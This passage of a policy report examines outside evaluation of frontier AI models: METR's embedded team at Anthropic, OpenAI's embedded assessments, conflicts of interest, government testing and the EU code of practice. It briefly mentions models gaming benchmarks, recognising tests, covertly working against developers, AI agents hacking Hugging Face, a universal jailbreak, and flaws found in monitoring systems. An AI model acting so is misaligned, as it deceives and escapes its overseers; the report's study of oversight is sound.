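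METR noted a redaction only if it considered the missing information highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. It removed several interesting supporting details without a note. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgment of what mattered, though METR had seen the material it removed. METR stood by its conclusions and called for clearer standards on what companies should disclose. It ran a second exercise from August to October 2026 and now also lists Amazon among its partners in such pilots.

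### Who chooses the testers

Critics object that the company being evaluated controls too much of the process. According to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, leading AI companies largely determine what evaluators assess, who does the work, who pays, what the public sees and how people interpret the results. Evaluators paid by the company have a conflict of interest, and even unpaid evaluators depend on the company's willingness to take part and may have to accept limits on what they report.

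The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, leaves these decisions to the companies in its guidance. It says they may bring in assessors "at the times and depths most likely to produce meaningful test signals". Some companies do not disclose whom they have chosen. *Frontier AI Auditing* gives the example of Google DeepMind, which often mentions outside assessments without naming the people or organisations involved.

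An evaluator can depend heavily on developers' invitations, as METR's record shows. METR lists 15 reports on the abilities of particular models or groups of models between March 2023 and September 2026, and it produced 12 of them in partnership with developers. The other three, produced without company involvement, covered models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba. METR could study these models without an invitation because their weights were available to download.

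Other critics think that the evaluators are too close to the companies. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR would probably have to withdraw if it were bound by the independence rules for accountants. Gyges adds that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it grants. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that a lead outside investigator of an incident at OpenAI is married to Paul Christiano, who recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. A METR spokesperson said that Christiano joined the board after the investigation had ended. METR takes no funding from the leading AI companies and has a policy on conflicts of interest. AI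 companies and safety officials say that the field has always been small, and that former employees of these companies are well suited to evaluating models.

Supporters of voluntary testing can argue that it has given outsiders steadily deeper access. In 2024, METR had access to o1-preview for six days. By 2025 it could read a model's reasoning and send written questions to the developer. In the 2026 pilot it examined internal models at four companies and published its findings without the companies' approval of the final text. METR considers even its restricted evaluations valuable, because they let both sides work out how to test a model without the friction of formal oversight.

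The terms of publication have improved further in at least one case. For METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic could redact non-public information, but METR could disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended significantly on the redacted material. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but publicly disagreed with the company by writing that those models might plausibly have crossed its early warning threshold. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's.

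The evidence supports this reply on depth, but the disclosed testing periods show no similar trend, since some in 2026 were shorter than the three weeks METR had with GPT-5 in 2025. Publication rights have not improved uniformly either. OpenAI took part in the pilot without a right to approve the public report, but a few months later its standard agreement for GPT-5.6 Sol again required approval. Henry Papadatos, director of the nonprofit SaferAI, told Curi that what the companies were doing was good, but that their goodwill was not enough.

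## Evaluators placed inside the companies

Contracted evaluators who receive a nearly finished model shortly before launch miss most of its development. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) lists three problems with this. A model may cause serious harm while only the company's staff are using it, for instance by trying to corrupt the training of its successor. The danger also depends on how well the company monitors its models and responds to warnings, which outsiders cannot examine through an API. Finally, a model may recognise a test and behave differently. Apollo argues that testing the final checkpoint could not have caught the recent hacking incident involving OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

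An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works inside a provider with access close to an employee's. METR has tried this on a small scale. According to METR, one of its staff spent three weeks attacking some of the systems that monitor Anthropic's internal AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. In October 2026, METR published the results of a similar exercise that one person from METR and one from Redwood Research carried out at OpenAI. OpenAI says it has patched the flaws that affected systems in use, but METR has not verified this, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

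### The METR team at Anthropic

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised to give a team of embedded evaluators continuing access. They would verify that the company followed its safety practices, report incidents, and help assess both how it trains its models and the finished products. On 15 October, Anthropic announced that a team from METR had started. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic gave them company equipment and office space. Anthropic said that they could use its internal tools and systems almost as freely as its own risk assessment staff.

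*Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) emphasises that Anthropic has no veto over what the team publishes. The company can require redactions only in defined categories, and METR may comment on them. METR set out its own conditions the same month in *Our approach to working with AI companies*. At Anthropic, it kept the right to disclose redactions and whether they mattered to its findings, as it had in its review of the company's risk report. By comparison, the contract for GPT-5.6 Sol allowed OpenAI to block conclusions that rested on non-public information.

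Anthropic says it cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work because some of it could help malicious people and some is commercially sensitive, such as information about computing power and training. It therefore shows this material to evaluators, who publish evidence and reasoned conclusions. Evaluators need the records on computing power and training to work out how fast a company's research is moving, so even a short list of commercially sensitive categories can include the most important evidence in a report.

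Anthropic also works with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and is in early talks with several other organisations, including Hugging Face. These other evaluators have less access than METR and narrower rights to publish. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's head of policy, said that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access, according to EconoTimes. Embedded assessments are especially hard to repeat, because a second team also needs the company to let it in.

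### OpenAI's four agreements

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged on 12 September that OpenAI would follow Anthropic's example. OpenAI published *Our first phase of embedded assessments* on 16 November. This phase included four organisations. The details in the table come from Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, and from *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), which quotes OpenAI's and Apollo's descriptions.

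| Assessor | Subject | Access |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months; at first selected models and checkpoints, training data, monitoring systems and conversations with researchers |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far | Checkpoints, transcripts from training and tests, and monitoring records for that run |
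| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking (gaming the measure of success) | Six weeks from early December; a handful of models with raw chains of thought, selected tests, and transcripts |
| Goodfire | What happens inside a model during training, to find and correct faults | Interpretability researchers who work with Goodfire's own software |

The scope is narrower at OpenAI than at Anthropic. Each assessor has a set subject and receives what OpenAI agrees is needed to study it. METR can choose its priorities and experiments, but only within the selected training run. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Transluce can request more access during the pilot. OpenAI decides whether to grant it, but Transluce will publish its requests and which of them OpenAI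 declined. A more complete assessment should follow in early 2027. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but concludes that the agreements do not fulfil Altman's pledge. He also thinks Goodfire's part looks much like contract work, because its main audience is OpenAI's researchers.

OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information in Apollo's two reports, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. Apollo can publish what it learned from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. This rule protects readers from rumours, but an employee's warning may reach the public only as a note that OpenAI declined to confirm something.

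Transluce has accepted a more serious restriction. It will test at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it cannot publish results about such models. Apollo argues for embedding evaluators largely because of the dangers of internal use, and the public will learn nothing about those dangers from Transluce's pilot. The full report will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so people other than OpenAI's executives will at least read the findings. Transluce can also take disputes over access or redactions to the committee.

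OpenAI can also ask for a delay. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that the principles OpenAI published for outside assessors in September included time to fix findings before publication. The November protocols also provide for disclosure periods. A delay makes sense for a flaw in a monitoring system, which someone could exploit before the company fixed it. It makes less sense for a finding that training rewards deception, because publishing that finding gives an attacker little help, and a long delay could keep it from the public until after the model's release.

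### How fast Anthropic's models are improving

*Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, was the first major product of METR's work inside Anthropic. It assessed how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. If AI systems do more and more of the work of building their successors, progress could outpace safety testing.

METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, starting two months before the company announced the arrangement. Bot Mutiny puts the effort at about two and a half full-time people over eleven weeks. METR's staff held about 15 interviews with Anthropic staff and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. They also read a private version of Anthropic's August risk report.

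The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. METR compared how fast the score rose in two periods:

acceleration = (points per year since October 2025) / (points per year from March 2024 to October 2025) ≈ 1.9.

At this rate, Anthropic's models improved in one year as much as they would previously have done in 1.9 years (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR says the difference may arise because the earlier figures for Anthropic's models were too low, or because those models are less tuned to benchmarks than their competitors.

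METR then weighed this result against its other evidence. It concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, but would not be surprised by a speedup of around 1.3 or 3 times. Most of the METR staff who worked on the assessment held this view, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). The estimate may be too high if the earlier period was unusually slow, or too low if research is closer to full automation than it appears. The benchmarks are also increasingly saturated, so they distinguish less well between strong models.

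A faster rate does not show that AI caused it. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not responsible, but thinks that factors other than AI probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025. Its guess is that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If the contributions simply add up, then at twice the old rate AI supplies

0.8 × (2 − 1) = 0.8

of the increase, and without it Anthropic would still be improving its models about 1.2 times as fast as before. METR calls the 80% figure substantially uncertain. It also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training on its own, although researchers had seen early signs that this might come soon.

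Access to Anthropic's private risk report let METR make a finding that outsiders could not have made. In August, Anthropic had told the public that AI made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the company's central estimate in the private version was just below two. Anthropic considered that estimate more likely too high than too low, but also thought it plausible that the true factor exceeded two. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of the main indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two". The public statement conveyed more confidence than the company had, although it was not false.

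### What Anthropic removed

METR could freely publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative for those conclusions. Anthropic said it did this because the confidential details could help its competitors develop AI faster.

This reason is plausible, because a competitor who learned what was holding Anthropic back, and how much its new methods had gained, could choose its own projects better. The missing material includes important intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress (how much better training methods have become), and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. If faster progress is dangerous, helping competitors is also a safety risk. But Anthropic alone decided what to redact, and readers cannot judge whether each redaction was necessary. For this report it could redact any non-public information,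 a much broader scope than the defined categories it announced in October.

Anyone who can pay for API calls can still run public benchmarks on Anthropic's released models and see whether scores have been rising faster since October 2025. Readers can examine METR's reasoning, compare its alternative estimates, and see from a table in the report what kinds of evidence it could and could not discuss. They have to trust METR on the rest, including the 80% guess, the finding about compute, and how much weight the redacted evidence deserves. Trust matters more here than it would for a simple measurement because much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and neither METR nor Anthropic's researchers were sure how to combine it. Another expert might have interpreted it differently, but outside experts cannot see it.

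Anthropic also influenced what METR studied. Bot Mutiny reports that, partway through the work, the company cancelled a planned check of how it divides its computing power between safety and improving capabilities, before METR had reached any conclusion about this. A company that cannot veto a report can therefore still prevent a finding by withdrawing the data. METR was at least able to tell readers that the check had been cancelled.

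### Who pays

METR took no payment from Anthropic, but it received free tokens, which it mostly used to analyse data. More generally, METR says that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have provided tokens, which it uses for evaluations, research and engineering. Gyges argues that tokens are worth money because they are these companies' main product, and thinks METR's could be worth millions of dollars. Gyges does not accuse METR of reselling them, but METR would have to buy tokens for its research if the companies stopped giving them away, so refusing cash removes only part of its dependence.

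METR has other funding, and raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. Gyges objects that some of its funding is also indirectly linked to Anthropic. Coefficient Giving, a large funder of nonprofit work on AI whose main donors have invested in Anthropic, funded the research centre from which METR emerged. METR's recent funding also includes $10 million from a programme at the research institute RAND that Coefficient Giving had financed. That is about 14% of the $71 million, if it is part of that total. Gyges suspects that Coefficient Giving intended the money for METR all along, but admits having no proof.

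Transluce and its staff take no payment from OpenAI for their pilot, but OpenAI pays for the computing power and provides devices and desks. Some of these costs are hard to avoid, since a company will not let evaluators copy confidential records to their own laptops.

Anthropic pays Accenture, although it considers pooled or public funding better. Accenture is so large that one evaluation contract can hardly affect its survival, which helps it meet Anthropic's requirement that evaluators not depend on the company financially. But in December 2025 the two firms announced a joint group to bring Claude to Accenture's corporate clients, so a damaging report could hurt Accenture's own sales. A nonprofit with no such business would risk less by criticising Claude, even if it had far less money.

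Others have proposed a common assessment fund. Companies would pay into it, perhaps in proportion to their size, and an independent party would choose and pay the evaluators. This would prevent a company from rewarding a lenient evaluator with another contract, but the company could still refuse entry to a strict one unless it had committed to accept whomever the independent party chose.

### The case against METR as a check

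Gyges published *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* in September 2026, after Amodei's promise but before the METR team's access became public. Gyges argues that METR is not a meaningful check, citing problems with its independence, staffing and authority. The most serious objection concerns the social ties between METR's staff and employees of AI companies. Gyges wants METR to hire an accounting firm to review its conflicts of interest in public.

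One member of METR's team for the November assessment had been discussing a job with Anthropic and declined an offer. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without the conflict review that person's work. These steps help, but a company that can hire its examiners has influence over them even if it never uses that influence deliberately. OpenAI's protocols provide for disclosure of conflicts and for cooling-off periods.

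Gyges points out that METR has about 35 employees, few of whom evaluate models, while Anthropic employs thousands. The six people at Anthropic would be about a sixth of METR's staff. They can't watch everything the company does, but they can investigate a limited question. A single person found new vulnerabilities in Anthropic's monitoring in three weeks. Small teams are useful for finding faults, but when they find none, that is little evidence about the parts of the company they had no time to examine.

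The objection about authority is that Anthropic can end the arrangement whenever it likes. METR said in the November assessment that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies. It had already admitted in the pilot Frontier Risk Report that its need for good relations influenced which redactions it contested. Even an honest evaluator could let a few doubtful redactions pass to keep access for the next report.

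METR has never described itself as the kind of check Gyges has in mind. In *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, it said that it had not meant to claim that it had audited anything or was providing meaningful oversight. Amodei's promise gave evaluators the larger role of making companies' commitments to slow down verifiable. So Gyges's criticism applies more to Amodei's description of evaluators than to METR's description of itself.

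Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was giving a personal view, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature. An auditor needs clear claims and settled methods, but AI companies do not make standardised claims about the risk of losing control of AI, and there is no agreed way to measure that risk. A model may do well on alignment benchmarks only because its training taught it to game them. Cotra therefore wants companies to publish the evidence so that researchers can argue about it and develop standards.

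This is a strong argument against treating any evaluator's approval as proof of safety. It also sets a standard that the November assessment did not meet, because the public got METR's judgment without most of the best evidence for it. Apollo Research is more optimistic about verification. Its *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators test specific safety claims by the developer and publish the results. Apollo's agreement with OpenAI follows this pattern, and one of the claims is that training did not give the model an incentive to subvert its controls. A claim this specific can at least turn out to be wrong, which would give evaluators something definite to report.

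### The comparison with bank examiners

Amodei supported the idea of embedded evaluators by citing banking, where government supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's employees. In the United States, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, has long stationed resident examiners at the largest ones. Embedded evaluators and resident bank examiners both work in the company's offices, read internal records and get to know the business over time, but they have very different powers.

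| | Resident bank examiner | METR team at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Basis of access | Federal law | Anthropic's consent |
| If the company withholds records | The bank breaks the law, and deliberately obstructing an examination can be a crime | METR can publish that it did not get them |
| If the examiner finds a serious problem | The agency can order changes, impose fines and remove managers | METR can publish its conclusions |
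| Who pays | Banks, through compulsory fees to the OCC | METR's donors; Anthropic supplies tokens, equipment and offices |
| What the public sees | Little, since examination reports are confidential | A report with Anthropic's redactions |

Gyges considers the comparison grossly misleading, because bank regulators work for the government and can send people to prison. This slightly exaggerates their power, since examiners refer suspected crimes to prosecutors, but the main point is right. A bank cannot expel an examiner for writing a critical report or cancel an inconvenient check halfway through, as Anthropic did. US law also bars senior examiners, for a year after they leave the agency, from taking a job at a bank they supervised, but no such law covers METR's staff.

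Examiners can be independent of the companies that pay for them. National banks pay fees for their own supervision, but they cannot choose their examiners or stop paying when they dislike the results. This legal obligation matters more than the source of the money, and a common assessment fund would lack it if companies could leave at will.

METR tells the public more about its findings than bank examiners do. Bank supervisors can keep their reports secret because they can act on them directly. METR has no such power, so its work can restrain Anthropic only if customers, investors, employees or lawmakers read what it publishes and respond. Redactions therefore weaken METR's kind of supervision more than secrecy weakens the OCC's. Some proposals would give embedded evaluators a legal right of entry, but evaluators without enforcement powers would still depend on what they could publish.

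## What governments negotiate and require

Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the two government bodies best known for testing AI models, have no legal right of access like the one bank examiners have. They test closed models before release because the providers agree to it. Since August 2026, the European Commission's AI Office, which enforces the EU's rules on general-purpose models, has been able to demand access to a model and have a provider fined for refusing.

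### From promises to agreements

In July 2023 Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and Inflection promised the White House that they would test their models for major risks, with independent experts doing part of the work, as O'Brien and Miller reported. In September the White House (2023) announced commitments from eight more companies. At the Bletchley Park summit that November, Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, announced that leading companies would also let governments test new models before release. Britain and the United States each set up an institute for this purpose. The promises had no legal force and did not specify what access the testers would get or for how long.

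These gaps soon caused delays. In February 2024 the Financial Times reported that companies were pressing the British government to explain which tests it would run, how long they would take, and what would happen if the testers found a danger. In April, Politico reported that most of the leading companies had still not given the institute access before release. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told Politico that such testing was a nice idea but very difficult to implement. METR later ran into such difficulty when OpenAI kept changing GPT-5.1-Codex-Max while METR was testing it.

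In August 2024 the US institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to their major new models before and after release. The agreements were still voluntary, but by the end of the year the US and British institutes had jointly tested an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their release.

In 2025 the British institute replaced "Safety" in its name with "Security", and the US one became CAISI. In May 2026 CAISI signed new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI, says the center has completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models still unreleased. Developers frequently supply versions with reduced or removed safeguards.

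Government testers often get deeper access than customers, but like METR they are short of time. This limited the British institute's test of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in April 2026. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that the institute found a universal jailbreak after six hours of expert work, which would have given ordinary users the model's hacking abilities. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem and that other outside testers had confirmed that the final configuration blocked all verified serious cyber jailbreaks, but the institute was unable to check that configuration properly.

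The test was still useful, since OpenAI learned of a serious fault in time to work on it before the launch. But the public had to rely on OpenAI's claim that the repair worked, and OpenAI was not obliged to delay the launch until the institute was satisfied.

### The model that Britain did not get

At the start of September 2026, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1, a model for cybersecurity and the life sciences, to approved users only. It had not submitted the model to the UK AI Security Institute. *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) describes this as a first for the company. Anthropic announced that it was limiting access to a set of US organisations and working with the US government to extend access to other partners, including international ones, as quickly as possible.

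A fuller explanation came out later that month. The White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the British institute until the US government had tested them, according to a Politico report summarised in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). A senior official told Politico that the United States wanted to secure its own systems before partners received the models, that the companies were American, and that this was the policy for every new frontier model.

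The security argument has some force for a model that is good at finding software flaws, because whoever has it first can fix those flaws first. But by the same argument, the delay left British systems exposed for longer. It is unclear how consistently the White House applied its policy. The British institute tested OpenAI's new Astra model around the time Anthropic released Mythos 5.1, although US officials may already have finished with Astra by then.

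It is also unclear how much of the decision was Anthropic's own. Politico reported only that the company appeared to have agreed to the request, and Anthropic declined to comment. Anthropic had reason to be careful, since the US government had banned exports of the previous generation of the model that summer and later restored access. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, reports that Anthropic refused twice within a month, but Stan and Jones name only Mythos 5.1.

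In the British government's first public reaction, the Cabinet Office said the institute was still collaborating closely with its industry partners, including Anthropic. But *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) describes fears in Britain that only the US government would review the most capable models.

On 12 October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that the institute would keep its access after all. According to *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* (Stan, 2026), Narayan said Britain had worked closely with the United States to achieve this, and the Telegraph reported that he had lobbied for it. He was "very confident" that the institute could test the latest models. But when a reporter asked whether the arrangement would last, he replied that a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed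 about the permanence of any outcome".

Britain's access therefore depends on the US government as well as on the companies. The institute is well funded and respected for its technical work, and it had tested Anthropic's models for years, but none of this entitled it to test the next one. An independent research group abroad would have even less bargaining power.

### What independent researchers learn from government tests

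A government institute's access to a model doesn't extend to outside researchers. An academic who doubts one of the institute's results can't repeat the test on the unreleased model and usually can't see the test questions. Independent researchers mostly see a summary on the institute's website or a few paragraphs in the provider's system card.

Such a summary can still be useful. After the GPT-5.5 test, other researchers knew that experts could break the safeguards in six hours and that the repair needed checking, but they lacked the information to test the same method on other companies' models. The British institute also publishes Inspect, free software that anyone can use to evaluate models they already have access to.

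The US government discloses less about how it tests. In August 2026 the White House reviewed its framework for evaluating models with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others, but decided not to release it, according to Fortune (2026). The companies being evaluated know the rules better than the researchers who might criticise those rules. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a research institute, called the secrecy "baffling" and objected to regulating such an important technology through secret, voluntary rules. Some secrecy is reasonable for tests of hacking or weapons, but it is harder to justify for general matters such as how long an evaluation lasts or what happens when a model fails.

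### When the EU code requires outside evaluators

The EU's AI Act places special duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which in practice means the most capable ones. A provider can show that it meets these duties by signing the voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (safety chapter by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025). Signatories must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

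A signatory has to carry out a full risk assessment before it puts such a model on the market. Its own staff test the model, and independent external evaluators must test it too unless one of two exemptions applies.

One exemption is for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model with regard to the same risk. The company has to establish three things:

1. It foresees no materially different way in which the new model could cause the harm.
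2. The new model scores no higher than the reference model on relevant benchmarks, apart from minor gains that do not materially increase the risk.
3. It knows of no other difference, for example in the design or the safeguards, that would materially increase the risk.

A small, cheap model that scores below last year's flagship would probably qualify. A new flagship that is much better at hacking would not qualify on cyberattack risk, though it might on manipulation risk. The reference model must have gone through the full assessment or been on the market before the code was published in July 2025, and the company must have no reasonable grounds to consider the model's risks unacceptable. Some reference models may therefore never have had an outside evaluator.

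The minor gains that are allowed could also add up. If a company used each release as the reference for the next, and each scored 2% higher than the last, the tenth would score about 22% above the starting point (1.02¹⁰ ≈ 1.22). A company that did this deliberately would have a weak defence, because signatories agree to interpret the code in light of its purpose of assessing and reducing systemic risks.

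The other exemption applies when a company searches early but cannot find a qualified evaluator. Samwald and colleagues give the example of a public call open for 20 business days. Qualified evaluators need significant expertise in the particular risk, experience in testing models and suitable information security, and they must agree to protect any confidential information they receive. Few organisations do this work, so the exemption may matter in practice. A company that uses it must justify it to the AI Office and treat the missing evaluation as an additional uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

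The company still chooses the evaluators, though it must explain its choice to the AI Office. The code requires the full assessment when a model goes on the market, so a company does not have to admit outside evaluators while only its own staff are using the model.

### Access, information and time

Much depends on the words "adequate" and "appropriate". The code's glossary defines "appropriate" as suitable and necessary for assessing or reducing the risk, using at least best practice. The standard is therefore what the evaluation requires, even if that is inconvenient for the company. But the company makes the first judgment, and it may consider whether deeper access could endanger the model's security.

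The code has separate provisions for evaluations before release and for research on models already on sale:

| | Before release | After release |
|---|---|---|
| Who gets access | Qualified evaluators whom the company appoints | An "adequate number" of evaluators, selected under criteria the company publishes |
| Access to the model | As appropriate, activations, gradients, raw output scores, chains of thought and the version with the fewest safeguards | The most capable version on sale and the version with the fewest safeguards, with their chains of thought where available |
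| Information | As appropriate, the system prompt (the provider's standing instructions), relevant training data, test sets and earlier results | No list |
| Time | At least 20 business days for most evaluations | No stated period |
| Cost | Adequate computing budget and engineering support from the company | Free access to the model |
| Publication | Evaluators control their findings, within their confidentiality obligations | The company can normally delay findings by no more than 30 business days |

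As written, this is much better than a $1,000 credit grant. It lists the kinds of access that may be given before release, including white-box access, and later proposals for standard access levels build on that list. But the words "as appropriate" mean that an evaluator who wants gradients has to show that the particular risk and method require them.

The code gives 20 business days (four working weeks) as an example of appropriate time, not a strict minimum. Evaluators should have enough time to design or adapt their tests, fix errors, run the tests and analyse the results. Repeating an existing test could take less time, and a new method might need more. METR had three weeks with GPT-5, which is 75% of the guideline, and the British institute had three working days with Claude Opus 4.6, which is 15%. These figures don't prove that OpenAI or Anthropic broke the code, since a company may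 satisfy it through a different evaluator who had longer.

The AI Office can check this better than the public can. The company must tell the office what access and resources the external evaluators received, or have the evaluators report this themselves. It must also supply the evaluators' available reports, as far as confidentiality permits. The office receives the company's own report without redactions, except those that national security law requires. Independent researchers get much less, because the company publishes only a summary, and only if one is needed to assess or reduce the risks. It can also remove sensitive commercial information from the summary.

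### Protection for good-faith research

The provisions for models already on sale include a safe harbour similar to the one Longpre and colleagues proposed in 2024. Signatories promise not to take "any legal or technical retaliation" against independent external evaluators for their testing or for publishing their findings. The promise covers lawsuits and account bans. Signatories also promise not to train models on the evaluators' inputs or outputs without express permission.

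The protection applies only if evaluators do not deliberately disrupt the service, misuse users' confidential data, endanger public safety or use their findings to threaten anyone. They must also follow the company's published disclosure procedure, which lets the company delay publication for 30 business days (about six weeks), and for longer only in exceptional cases, such as when disclosure would materially increase the risk. This compares well with the terms of Anthropic's weapons bounty.

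However, the safe harbour is part of a scheme for evaluators whom the company has selected to study systemic risks. It would probably not have helped Reid Southen against Midjourney, and would not help a student who studies bias in job references without first applying to the company. A company could also publish selection criteria that only a few established organisations can meet. It has no duty to provide free access if the model counts as similarly safe or safer.

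### Who signed, and what enforcement has shown

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies as full signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which contains the provisions on outside evaluators. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Meta are not on the list. Meta had announced in 2025 that it would not sign (Euronews, *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code*, 2025).

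The clearest European rules on outside evaluators bind only the companies that sign up to them. Other companies still have to comply with the AI Act, but they can do so in other ways. The act requires them to evaluate models with systemic risk, and mentions independent external testing only as one possibility. A company that hasn't signed, such as Meta, could therefore argue that its own tests suffice.

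The duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), a report for the Chinese business news service Yicai, lists the AI Office's new powers. The office can request documents, evaluate a model and demand access for that purpose, order a company to make changes, and impose fines. *The EU can now inspect AI models* (Stan, 2026) reports that the office can also restrict access to a model on the European market. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the percentage sets the limit for any company with a turnover above €500 million.

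The power to evaluate could also help some outside researchers directly. The act allows the Commission to appoint independent experts to test a model on its behalf, through an API or other technical means, including access to source code. The Commission would choose the researchers, and the company would have to give them access. No other arrangement described so far has both of these features for closed models. But the experts would work for the Commission, and could not expect to pursue their own questions or publish everything they found.

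So far enforcement has been modest. The AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff just before the powers took effect, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). On 24 August the office sent providers its first formal requests for information. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler considers their title, "Simple request for information", misleading because the requests were not so simple. As far as is publicly known, the office has not yet forced a company to open a model to evaluators.

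Brando Benifei, who steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, wants the office to be more active. He complained that the EU had learned from a company's blog post that two OpenAI models had broken into Hugging Face's systems. The Commission has since opened a channel for anyone to report suspected violations and a confidential one for people who work with AI providers. An evaluator who suffers retaliation can therefore complain, but no published decision yet shows how the office would respond.

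### The accord and the proposals in the United States

The US government has relied on promises. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers of control. The company monitors its models, and an internal team checks that the monitoring works. An independent external auditor or evaluator then assesses whether the controls are effective, and an independent board committee receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

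This goes beyond the 2023 promise in one respect, because the outsider has to assess the company's controls as well as its models. But the accord creates no legal duty, though Trump described it as morally binding. The published descriptions mention no minimum access, testing period or right for the evaluator to publish. A company could comply by hiring an auditor whose report only its board reads. Amodei signed the accord but called it only "a start", according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). David Sacks, an adviser to Trump on AI, praised the companies for accepting responsibility. The accord does not rule out future laws.

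In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* proposed a law that would require outside testing for the leading AI companies and place evaluators inside them. Axios reported that Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes regulation to serve its own interests.

The charge that the proposal favours Anthropic is partly plausible. Anthropic already has METR's staff in its offices and could adapt to such a law more easily than a company that has never admitted outsiders. Testing requirements also cost small companies proportionally more than large ones. But a law limited to the leading companies would exempt most small competitors, and Anthropic would lose its freedom to end its arrangement with METR. Whether the proposal favours Anthropic depends largely on details such as who selects the evaluators, who pays them, and whether a company can redact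 their reports.

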